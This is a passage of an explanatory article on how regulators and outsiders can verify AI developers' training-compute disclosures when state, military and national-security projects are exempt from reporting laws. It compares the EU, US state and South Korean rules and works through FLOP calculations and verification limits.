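# Verifying AI training compute disclosures when state and military projects are exempt from reporting

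## What compute disclosures say and what it means to verify them

A compute disclosure is a report by an AI developer or a state of how much computing power was used to train an AI model or is available to train one. The European Union bases some legal duties on that amount, as the United States did for a time, and several proposed international agreements on AI depend on it. Work for the military, the intelligence services or other parts of the state is often exempt from reporting, so anyone verifying disclosures has to take into account large computing projects that nobody had to disclose.

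### Training runs and FLOP

A large AI model is a network of many billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In a training run, thousands of chips pass data through the network and adjust the weights a little at a time, often for months, so that the model's predictions improve. Under a presidential order since revoked, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". This covers both pre-training, the long first stage on a broad mass of data, and the later fine-tuning that shapes the model's behaviour. Running the finished model for users is called inference, and it uses the same kinds of chip.

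Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. Each operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Chips often multiply and add in a single step, which the Commerce proposal counted as two operations. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations a chip can do each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. On that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

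Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. A chip with twice the H100's capacity counts as two. The H100's peak is close to 10^15 FLOP/s, based on the figure in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI. A hundred thousand H100s have a combined peak of about 10^20 FLOP/s, but real runs reach only part of the peak. At a third of it, those chips would need about five weeks to perform 10^26 FLOP.

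### Why regulators count compute

Regulators want to know which models deserve scrutiny before anyone builds them, and compute is one of the few things a developer can state in advance. It is also informative because a model's error rate falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows, though particular abilities arrive less predictably. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds a physical argument. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see, whereas leading models need large stocks of specialised chips in large buildings, which gives outsiders hardware to count. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

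Reporting rules therefore use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute or a size of cluster above which a duty to report applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The American order set its reporting threshold at 10^26, roughly five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that only the European threshold is still in force. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* reports that California has since enacted a law that combines compute with a company's revenue.

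None of these numbers measures danger. Improvements made after pre-training can have the same effect as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute, and some risky biological models need very little compute. Ansari adds that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model does more computing each time someone uses it, which could keep the model under a threshold. Ansari's conclusion that a threshold works as a first screen but cannot be a whole regime seems right. Even a perfectly verified FLOP count would not establish how dangerous a model is.

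Training compute figures are hard to check because there is no agreed standard for calculating them. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU's total also includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. Honest calculations for the same model can therefore produce different totals, so a mismatch between a company's figure and an outsider's does not by itself show that anyone lied.

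### Runs, clusters and the division of compute

Disclosures come in several forms, which provide different information. Under the Commerce proposal, a company had to notify the department if it carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. It also had to report acquiring a computing cluster, a set of machines joined by fast networking, with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. By the arithmetic above, that is roughly 100,000 H100s. A run report describes training that a developer has done or plans to do, while a cluster report describes the computing capacity its owner has, whether the machines are training a model, serving customers or standing idle.

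*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, similarly distinguishes declaring who owns clusters from declaring how they are used. Ownership is easier to ask for, because declarations of use, under its scheme, would contain model weights and training code, the most valuable secrets an AI company has. A list of data centres is less useful to a rival. An adversary could use it to choose military targets, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

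A developer can also report how it divides its compute among activities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a breakdown in FLOP across pre-training, later training stages, evaluation, experiments, the company's own use of its models, and service to customers. It rates the feasibility as moderate to high because companies probably already track these figures closely to control costs. The main difficulty would be agreeing on the categories.

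Companies rarely publish such a breakdown, and little evidence exists on how they divide their compute. Denain and Wu estimated how much of companies' spending on research and development compute went to final training runs, the ones that produce released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed the necessary figures. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. These are shares of money, with wide error bars, and research tends to use chips less efficiently than a final run does, so the split in FLOP may be less lopsided. Even so, if a regulator subtracted a law-abiding company's reported runs from everything its clusters could have computed in a year, most of the total could easily remain. Without a breakdown of how the company used its compute,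 that remainder would be weak evidence of an unreported run.

### Correctness and completeness

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Verifying a disclosure means checking whether what the developer declared is true (correctness) and whether the developer declared everything it had to (completeness).

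A compute disclosure can be incorrect, incomplete, or both. If a company trains a model with 6 × 10^26 FLOP and reports 2 × 10^26, its disclosure is incorrect. If it reports two runs accurately but omits another of the same size, everything it reports is true, but its disclosure is incomplete. An incorrect figure can also cause an omission. For example, if a company records a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP as 8 × 10^25, the run appears to fall below the American threshold, and the company would not have to report it based on that figure.

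To check that a disclosure is correct, the checker starts from a document that identifies the model and developer, and can ask for records. To check that disclosures are complete, the checker has to look for unreported runs or clusters without knowing whether any exist. The Commerce proposal shows how little paperwork helps with this. It would have let the department send back a notification with missing answers, but that would not reveal a run that was never reported. A company that had once reported a run or a cluster would also have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing further to report, but this requirement would not have applied to a company that had never reported anything.

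Baker and colleagues break the problem down further. A checker must establish that declared uses of compute are what the developer claims and comply with the rules, that the clusters it knows about have no undeclared large-scale use, and that there are no large clusters it doesn't know about. A determined violator will pick whichever of these checks is easiest to beat, so a scheme's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest check. An excellent method for auditing declared runs therefore adds little if hiding a data centre is easy. The estimate is rough because a violator could also spread small violations across several checks.

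The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from nuclear inspection, where the same weakness had serious consequences. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what states declare about their nuclear material. Its inspectors historically started with the correctness of a state's first report, according to an article in the IAEA's bulletin. In 1991 the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that inspections should verify both correctness and completeness, according to a chronology from the U.S. Department of Energy. According to the bulletin article, the completeness problem "cannot, independent of circumstances, be effectively addressed" unless the state cooperates to a high degree. AI chips differ from uranium, but there is no obvious reason to expect the problem to be easier for computing.

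### Declared, exempt and undeclared projects

Whether a disclosure is complete depends on what the rules require. A declared project appears in a disclosure. An exempt project would have to appear there if the law did not exclude state, military or national security work. An undeclared project had to appear but does not. Exempt and undeclared projects are both missing from the register, but only the undeclared project's absence breaks the law. A training run below the reporting threshold is neither exempt nor undeclared, because it would not have to be reported even without the exclusion.

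The IAEA keeps the same categories apart. Its safeguards glossary (2022) uses "undeclared" only for material or activities that a state was required to declare and did not. It has a separate term, "non-application" of safeguards, for nuclear material that a state may lawfully withdraw from inspection for a permitted military use, such as naval propulsion. ("Exemption" covers lesser cases, such as small quantities.) The state must inform the agency of the withdrawal, and the two must agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which inspection lapses. Inspectors therefore know that some material is outside inspection and broadly why.

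A compute rule can exclude military work without requiring any notice of it. A new, unregistered data centre with 50,000 H100s may therefore be training a model for a defence ministry under a valid exclusion, or a commercial model whose owner decided not to report it. The chips, cooling equipment and electricity bill could be identical in both cases. The differences are in the contract, the customer and the legal authority, which satellite images don't show.

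The outsider's estimate may also be wrong. The building might hold half as many chips as assumed, or the chips might be running inference rather than training. Unexplained compute can therefore come from a lawful exempt project, an unlawful undeclared one or a measurement error, and these require very different responses.

### Who is checking whom

Baker and colleagues call the party that tries to show compliance the Prover and the party that tests the claim the Verifier. The Prover may be a company or a government, and the Verifier may be a public body or an independent third party. Who fills each role matters more when some projects are exempt from reporting, because what the Verifier already knows determines how much the Prover still has to explain.

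The simplest case is a regulator verifying a company's disclosures. The regulator can demand records, and its government knows which of its own projects are exempt. The office reading the disclosures may lack clearance to know about those projects, but someone else in the government can tell it whether an unregistered building belongs to one of them. In this case, exemptions are largely a problem of communication between departments.

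Researchers, journalists and voters are in a much worse position. They may want to check on companies or learn what their own government is building, but they have no power to demand an answer on either. Reports to a regulator may not help them, since the Commerce proposal would have kept all filings confidential. They have to rely on outside estimates, which are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimated that Google DeepMind had between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents of computing power available at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because nobody outside Google knows how the company divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. It spans 1.5 million H100-equivalents, fifteen times the roughly 100,000 H100s that would have triggered a cluster report, so a sizeable exempt project could fit within the uncertainty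 about this one company.

When one state checks another, the Verifier may have satellites and spies, and perhaps a treaty that entitles it to declarations. It knows very little about the other side's exempt projects, though it knows its own well. The other side can also use a state's resources to hide what it is doing. Scher and Thiergart mainly have this case in mind when they ask how the United States and China might verify each other's compliance. If the Verifier discovers that a company in the other country is hiding a training run, it must also work out whether that country's government is behind it, a problem that a domestic regulator mostly avoids.

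An invented example shows how far apart these positions are. Suppose a country has 1 million H100-equivalents and, for now, that everyone knows the exact total. Their owners have declared 700,000, and published figures cover half of those. Exempt projects use another 200,000.

| Verifier | Declared capacity it knows of | Exempt capacity it knows of | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country's own regulator, with clearance | 700,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
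| Another state that receives the declarations | 700,000 | 0 | 300,000 |
| The public | 350,000 | 0 | 650,000 |

Only the regulator's 100,000 in the last column is suspicious, and part of it could be error, because in practice no one would know the 1 million exactly. The other state sees a gap three times as large and cannot tell which two-thirds of it is lawful. Good intelligence might shrink that gap, as might a statement from the first government if the other state had some reason to believe it.

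## Which state and military projects are exempt

Whether a state or military project is exempt depends on the wording of each law, which varies widely. Of the five instruments compared below, only the EU's AI Act clearly requires developers to report their training compute to a public authority. The others that have a compute threshold use it to determine which developers must produce documents about risk.

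### What the laws require and leave out

| Law | Threshold | What must be reported, and to whom | State and military work left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks; documentation that includes training compute | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes; member states' own security powers |
| Council of Europe AI convention | None | Periodic reports by states on how they apply the treaty | National defence; activities "related to" national security |
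| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Published safety framework and model reports; risk summaries and incident reports to a state office | Anything that strictly conflicts with a federal contract |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | Much as in California, plus a statement of ownership | Government bodies |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, with other criteria | Results of risk management, to the science ministry | AI used solely for national defence or security |

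Article 52 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold, or after the provider knows it will. Developers plan large runs in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The provider must also keep technical documentation, including the compute used, which the Commission's AI Office can request. These duties began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

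Article 2(3), as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, contains two exclusions. The first preserves member states' powers over national security, "regardless of the type of entity entrusted" with the task, so it covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service as well as the service itself. The second removes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The word "exclusively" narrows the second exclusion considerably. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, part of the Act's preamble, a system supplied for both military and civilian purposes stays within the Act, as does a military system later used for ordinary policing.

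Article 4(2) of South Korea's AI Basic Act similarly exempts AI developed and deployed exclusively for national defence or security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. A presidential decree designates the systems that qualify. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was to specify the defence and security tasks, which should leave less room for argument than the European wording. Government agencies remain subject to the Act when they develop or provide AI in a business-related context. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists compute above 10^26 FLOP as one criterion for the safety duties, alongside state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights. The ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines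 during 2026, so developers have had little reason to test the limits of the exemption.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a human rights treaty with no compute threshold and no direct obligations for developers. The European Commission (2025), proposing that the EU join it, summarised three exclusions. National defence is excluded entirely because the Council of Europe's own statute excludes it. National security activities are excluded on the understanding that states still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. Research on systems not yet available for use is excluded unless testing could interfere with rights. That exclusion would cover a good deal of training, whether or not a military paid for it. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) adds that the security exemption applies whatever type of entity does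 the work. The exemption covers activities "related to" national security, which is a much looser test than "exclusively for". If a company trained one model for both its customers and an intelligence agency, a government could plausibly call the whole run related to national security.

California's SB 53 has no general military exclusion. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. On releasing the model, the developer must publish the release date, supported languages, intended uses and other basic facts, but need not publish the training compute. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including sending the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of catastrophic risks from their own internal use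 of models. Under Section 5(d), however, the act does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A contract that forbade the developer to reveal a model's existence would probably meet that test, though one that only made compliance awkward presumably would not.

New York's RAISE Act copies much of this but lacks the contract clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires a frontier developer to be a "person", which it defines as individuals, companies and other "nongovernmental" groups. A federal laboratory would therefore have no obligations under the act. The act also excludes universities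 doing academic research and Empire AI, a publicly backed computing consortium in the state. Large developers must file a statement every two years naming their main owners and contacts. The statement need not mention compute, though the state office that receives it may add reporting requirements by regulation.

### Federal policy in the United States

President Biden's order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the order through quarterly reports. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) quoted the rule's aim of collecting information from US companies that were developing the most capable models, planned to, or had the hardware to do so. The duty to report a training run therefore depended mainly on who was training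 the model. A federal agency training a model on its own machines would not have had to report it, but a company training one for the Pentagon had no obvious exemption. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule.

The next federal measure, Executive Order 14409, dealt with access to models. Signed by President Trump on 2 June 2026, it invites developers to let the government test powerful models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank broadly supportive of the administration, explains that the National Security Agency, the Treasury and other bodies choose the models through a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Participation is voluntary and no compute threshold applies. Because the scheme gives the government access to developers'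 models, it does not cover models that agencies build for themselves. A separate presidential memorandum directs how national security agencies use AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this, and The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 consists of voluntary commitments by companies, so it does not cover an agency's own training runs. Whether it covers a company's classified contracts is less clear, because the company may need the government's permission to reveal anything about them.

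### Actor, purpose, contract and classification

These exclusions work in four ways, and a verifier needs different evidence to confirm each.

An exemption by actor depends on who trains the model. New York's definition of "person" is the clearest example. Outsiders can often check a claim to this exemption, because land records, budgets and procurement notices tend to show whether a government owns a facility. Its limits are also fairly clear, since a contractor does not become a government body by working for one.

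The European and Korean exemptions depend mainly on a project's purpose, so a company using the same chips may have to report one training run but not the next. Purpose depends on customers and intentions, and it can change partway through a project. In practice, the developer makes the initial decision about whether its work qualifies, and the AI Act does not require it to tell anyone about that decision.

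The exemption in California's Section 5(d) depends on the terms of a contract. A regulator could settle a dispute by reading the contract, if the parties were free to show it. But the parties also write the contract, so a federal agency that wanted to keep a project out of California's filings could ask for a confidentiality term that conflicts with the act, and the developer would have little reason to object.

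Classification usually removes information from a disclosure rather than exempting a whole project. In both California and New York, developers may redact published documents to protect national security or to comply with federal law. They must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is broader and lets a member state withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. The redaction rules are better for verification than an unannounced exclusion because readers can at least see that something is missing.

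### Hard cases

Suppose a company trains a commercial model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, notifies the Commission, and later adapts it for a defence ministry. The notification still stands because the base model is still on the market, but the adapted system is outside the AI Act if the ministry uses it only for defence. The public record would understate total compute by about 3% if the adaptation took another 10^24 FLOP, and by half if it took another 3 × 10^25. California's act would not apply in either case, because the total stays below 10^26 operations. Above that threshold, supplying the adapted version to a third party would count as deployment, and the company would have to publish a new report for a substantially modified model unless a federal contract conflicted with that duty.

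A contractor's cluster that serves both civilian and classified customers is a harder case. None of the five instruments requires the owner to report the cluster's capacity. The abandoned Commerce rule would have required it, and because that rule measured theoretical maximum performance, the owner would have had to report the whole cluster without saying who used it. Rules that cover individual runs can miss the classified work. If that work occupied a cluster of 100,000 H100s for half the year, the owner could complete five training runs of 10^26 FLOP at the five-week pace calculated earlier, and all five could lawfully go unreported under a purpose exemption. No law requires the owner to disclose how the cluster's hours were divided between civilian and classified work.

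In a third case, a developer trains a base model exclusively for defence and then sells it commercially. This would have been difficult under an early draft of the European exclusion, which referred to systems developed exclusively for military purposes (quoted in European Center for Not-for-Profit Law [ECNL], 2022). The final exclusion depends on supply and use instead, so training a model for defence does not exempt it permanently. Once the developer puts the model on the EU market, the developer becomes a provider and owes a notification and documentation for a training run that may have finished years earlier and whose records might still be classified.

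New York's definitions seem to leave a gap when a government agency trains a model and hands it to a company. The agency is not a "person" under those definitions, so it is not a frontier developer. The company is one only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. A company that added a little fine-tuning could therefore sell a very large model that has no frontier developer. California's act has the same wording on the company but does not define "person" so narrowly.

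The EU AI Act's exclusion for exclusive military use covers AI "systems", but the duty to notify applies to general-purpose AI "models". Under the Act, a model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as an interface. The difference in wording seems deliberate, because the research exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) refer to "AI systems or AI models". Read literally, the military exclusion does not cover a model on its own.

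The consequences are probably smaller than this suggests. The exclusion protecting member states' security powers is not limited to systems, so a company training a model for its own country's intelligence service could rely on it. The duties on model providers also apply only when someone places a model on the EU market, which a ministry training a model for itself may never do. The literal reading matters most for a company that sells a general-purpose model only to armed forces. Notifying the Commission would be safer for that company, but a member state might well tell it not to.

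### Reasons for exemptions, and objections

Secrecy about capabilities is the most obvious reason to exempt this work. Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, so dated figures would help a rival estimate an intelligence service's capabilities and when it gained them. Even a notice confirming only that a large run was under way could be useful to an adversary. Filings also pose an operational security risk because they identify companies, sites and responsible staff, whom a foreign service could then try to recruit or attack. Regulators' offices are not built to hold military secrets, and each additional reader adds some risk.

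Limits on the EU's legal powers would justify some exemptions even if nothing were secret. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, so EU legislators could not assign it to the Commission. Recital 24 of the AI Act adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI, and the Slovenian presidency's draft, which ECNL quotes, linked this to the use of lethal force. The argument about lethal force seems a poor fit for compute reporting, because a duty to state how many FLOP went into a training run has little to do with how soldiers use a weapon, and international law contains no equivalent duty.

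Civil society groups object mainly to blanket exclusions. ECNL (2023) pointed out that human rights treaties already allow states to restrict rights on national security grounds, provided that the restriction has a clear basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. A blanket exemption removes the need to meet those conditions. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at ECNL, criticised the Council of Europe convention's obligations as "overbroad and fraught with caveats", in remarks quoted by SecurityWeek. SecurityWeek itself complained that a state can call almost anything a matter of national security at times of geopolitical tension.

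A contributor to the legal site Verfassungsblog noted that the AI Act excludes national security but not public security, and that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. An agency that uses the same model against foreign spies and organised crime, for example, does both. The exclusion may also conflict with EU case law, and a future ruling could narrow it. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law applies when a state orders telecoms companies to hand data to its intelligence agencies. By analogy, a private firm that trains a model for a state might be less exempt from EU law than Article 2(3) suggests.

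The reasons for exemption are strong grounds for withholding a project's details, but weaker grounds for withholding the fact that some exempt computing exists. The limits of EU competence explain why Brussels should not receive a report about a national intelligence project, but a national authority could still receive one. Some legislators want national rules for defence AI in general. In January 2026, 33 South Korean lawmakers from the ruling party and the largest opposition party proposed a separate law for it, because the AI Basic Act had left the sector without rules on development and safety management, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026).

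### State and military projects known to the public

Governments have announced several large civilian or mixed computing projects. In October 2025 Nvidia said that it and Oracle would build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, for the US Department of Energy at Argonne National Laboratory. A Blackwell chip is more powerful than an H100, so Solstice would exceed the cluster threshold in the old Commerce proposal. A month later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the department to combine federal supercomputers and data to train scientific AI models. The department also runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, so it owns both civilian and classified computers.

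Most public information about US military AI concerns commercial models. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These amounts are small compared with the cost of a frontier training programme, which suggests the contracts are for adapting and using existing models rather than training new base models. The evidence from China is patchier but also suggests military use of commercial models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that procurement notices from the People's Liberation Army referred to models by DeepSeek, a private Chinese company. Such notices list what an army wants to buy, so they provide very little evidence about what it trains in its own facilities.

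Europe's largest publicly funded machine is JUPITER, a civilian supercomputer in Germany. Its roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips give it about a quarter of the capacity that would have triggered an American cluster report. The EU also plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. In 2024, France's armed forces ministry chose Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Orange to build a classified supercomputer for AI near Paris. The ministry announced the machine but keeps its work secret, so outsiders can know that an exempt project exists without knowing about its training runs.

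A crash programme could be far larger than any of these. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how large a training run the US government could carry out if it pooled private companies' chips and spent as large a share of GDP as it had on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. Apollo's share peaked at 0.8%, or about $244 billion a year today. Three years of spending at that rate, with four-fifths going on hardware that improves by 30% a year, would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

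Berg and Ho checked this figure by projecting Nvidia's sales. If the project obtained most of the chips in the country, it would have about 27 million H100-equivalents and could reach 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Their final estimate was 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, nearly 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Such a project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but they thought the government could supply it by concentrating gas-fired capacity already planned for 2027.

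Berg and Ho's estimate, from July 2025, is an upper limit on what might be possible, and they do not predict that it will happen. They assume ample money and political support. They note that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, and that developers need time for trial runs before attempting something so much bigger. The estimate does not specify how secret the project would be. Full secrecy is hard to imagine, since the project would have to take over most of the country's AI chips. A project using 1% of those chips would be much easier to keep secret and would still have 270,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what would have triggered a cluster report.

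### Models that companies have not disclosed

Some large models are not public even though no exemption covers them. Companies use new models internally for weeks or months before release, while staff fine-tune them, build safeguards and reduce running costs. The America First Policy Institute calls these "undisclosed models" and estimates that in early 2026 they were about two months ahead of the best public ones. OpenAI, for instance, announced o3 four months before releasing it, and its staff had the model even before the announcement.

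The June 2026 order covers models that a developer plans to release. It also provides for the government and developers to discuss whether a model "under development" has the relevant capabilities, but the institute considers it unclear whether this includes access or testing. The export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on two Anthropic models later that month had a similar gap. They named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not their successors, one of which had reportedly finished training before the month ended.

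State law fills part of this gap. California's quarterly summaries cover risks from large developers' internal use of models, even if the models are never released. But the duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the summaries need not include compute. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has never released a model. If its revenue is below that limit, it could train a model above the compute threshold and owe California no model report until it deployed one. In the EU, the duties on model providers depend on placing a model on the market. The AI Act's preamble indicates that some internal use counts as placing a model on the market, but not purely internal use that is inessential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

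A model that no rule requires the developer to report is, like a run below the threshold, neither exempt nor undeclared, though to an outsider it looks much like a model that is one or the other. The institute proposes requiring or inviting leading companies to report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their best undisclosed models, including the computing power used to run them. The government would then learn about inference on those models. To account for training as well, the reports would have to include the FLOP used in runs that had not yet produced a usable model.

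## Checking the declared size of a training run

A verifier can check a developer's declared figure against the two standard ways of calculating a training run's compute, from the chips or from the model. The two methods use different records, so a false figure would have to match both to go undetected. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods and let developers choose between them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, covers the same methods and discusses the difficulty of applying them to complex model designs.

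### The two formulas

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the average fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and some fail. If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. In one of the Commission's examples, a small model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on H100s. With a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

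The model method needs no information about chips:

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the words or parts of words it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter multiplies one number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The training program then compares the model's prediction with the real next token and works backward. This backward pass takes about four operations per parameter, two to carry the error back to the previous layer and two to calculate how far to adjust the parameter.

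Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the formula requires the number of active parameters, which may be a small fraction of the total.

The formula also leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones in the same passage. In a standard design, this work adds to the formula's result a fraction equal to the passage length divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside the network). For a model 12,000 wide, passages of 8,000 tokens add about 6%, but passages of 128,000 tokens add nearly 90%. The Commission's footnote instead compares passage length with the total number of parameters, a test that any modern language model would pass. A developer who relied on it could in good faith leave out a large amount of computing.

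### What the developer has to count

Neither formula specifies which compute to count. As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best 10 and discards the rest, the compute for all 100 counts.

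Whether a developer counts the generated tokens it discards can change the total considerably. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, which uses two operations per parameter. A model with 10^12 active parameters would therefore use 4 × 10^25 FLOP to generate 2 × 10^13 tokens. A developer who kept a tenth of those tokens and counted only that tenth would report 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The developer can leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and exploratory research, even if the research led to better training methods. It can also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score another model's answers. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later, and the declared figure excludes this recomputation too. The chips still perform the repeated calculations, so a raw count of their operations can exceed a correct declaration.

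The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and expects the developer to document its assumptions. The true figure behind a declared 3 × 10^26 FLOP could therefore be anywhere from 2.1 × 10^26 to 3.9 × 10^26. The margin matters most near a threshold. A developer could calculate 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, below the EU's threshold of 10^25, when the true figure was 1.1 × 10^25. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier) argues that such technical ambiguities create loopholes, and proposes principles for accounting standards that would be harder to game.

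### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds and an H100's peak is about 10^15 FLOP/s, so the run takes about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The other method multiplies the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens, then by 6. For a model with 10^12 active parameters and 5 × 10^13 training tokens, this gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is close to the first estimate. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site draws 150 megawatts and uses 324 gigawatt-hours over the 90 days.

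Suppose a verifier has established the number of chips, the dates and the power draw. At 100% utilisation, the cluster could have performed 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. The table shows what the verifier could conclude from each of four possible declarations.

| Declared compute | Utilisation it implies | Judged by chips, dates and power | Judged by parameters and tokens as well |
|---|---|---|---|
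| 10^27 FLOP | 129% | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 39% | Consistent | Consistent |
| 10^26 FLOP | 13% | Possible, if the chips also served users | Contradicted |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 4% | Possible, if the chips mostly served users | Contradicted |

The hardware evidence gives a maximum for the size of the run but almost no minimum. A minimum would be more useful, because a developer who wants to avoid regulation will declare too little. Power draw makes it hard for the developer to claim that the chips stood idle, since idle chips use far less electricity, but the developer could still claim they were serving users, which can draw about as much power as training. Billing and traffic records would be a better test, because serving users on that scale should leave plenty of both.

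Power draw is more useful for checking the number of chips. If the developer declared only 30,000 H100s at a site drawing 150 megawatts, the site would be using 5 kilowatts per chip, over three times the expected amount. A regulator can ask for the electricity bill, while an outsider may have to infer the load from satellite images of cooling equipment.

Even the contradiction in the table's top row depends on the assumption that the run used 16-bit arithmetic, which is the basis for the 10^15 figure. H100s perform 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast, and the Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. A run entirely in 8-bit arithmetic could in theory reach 10^27 FLOP at about 64% utilisation. That would be remarkably efficient, but a verifier would have to ask about precision before calling the declaration false.

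The last column depends on knowing how many tokens the developer used. An inspector who has the weights can count the parameters but not the training tokens, and the parameter count is a poor guide to the token count. The Commission's examples include a model with about 870 training tokens per parameter and another with 60,000. A third model was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so anyone who knew only the size of its dataset would have underestimated its compute by a factor of 164. A developer who wanted to declare less compute would do best to understate the number of tokens, and a verifier would need the training logs to detect this.

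### How far off an outside estimate can be

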